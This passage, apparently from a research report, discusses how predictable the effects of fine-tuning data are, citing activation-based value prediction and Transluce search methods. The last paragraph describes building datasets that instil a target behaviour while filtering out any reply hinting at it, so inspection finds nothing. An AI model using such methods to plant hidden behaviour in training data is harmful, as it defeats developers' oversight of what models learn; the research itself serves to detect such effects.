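These results probably understate how predictable ordinary training data is. The searches favoured datasets with surprising effects, and participants did better on the ones that other language models could easily predict. The effects were often small, and some did not reappear when the researchers retrained on the same dataset. Real training sets are far larger and mix many sources, which could cancel out such effects or make them harder to trace.

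Examining a model's internal activity may reveal patterns that readers miss. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* compared training examples with the model's internal representations of different values to predict which values would rise or fall. The predictions were usually better than chance, but the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive". On a dataset of ordinary coding requests answered with faulty code, a method based on the meaning of the text failed to predict the change in values, while one based on the model's activity was moderately successful.

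The Transluce collection also shows that training data can have a surprising side effect without containing unusual users. One of the search methods kept the requests from real training examples and rewrote only the replies. Another used a model with the target behaviour to answer a general pool of requests, then removed any reply that mentioned or hinted at that behaviour. A developer who examined only the mix of users in such a dataset would find nothing to explain what the model had learned.
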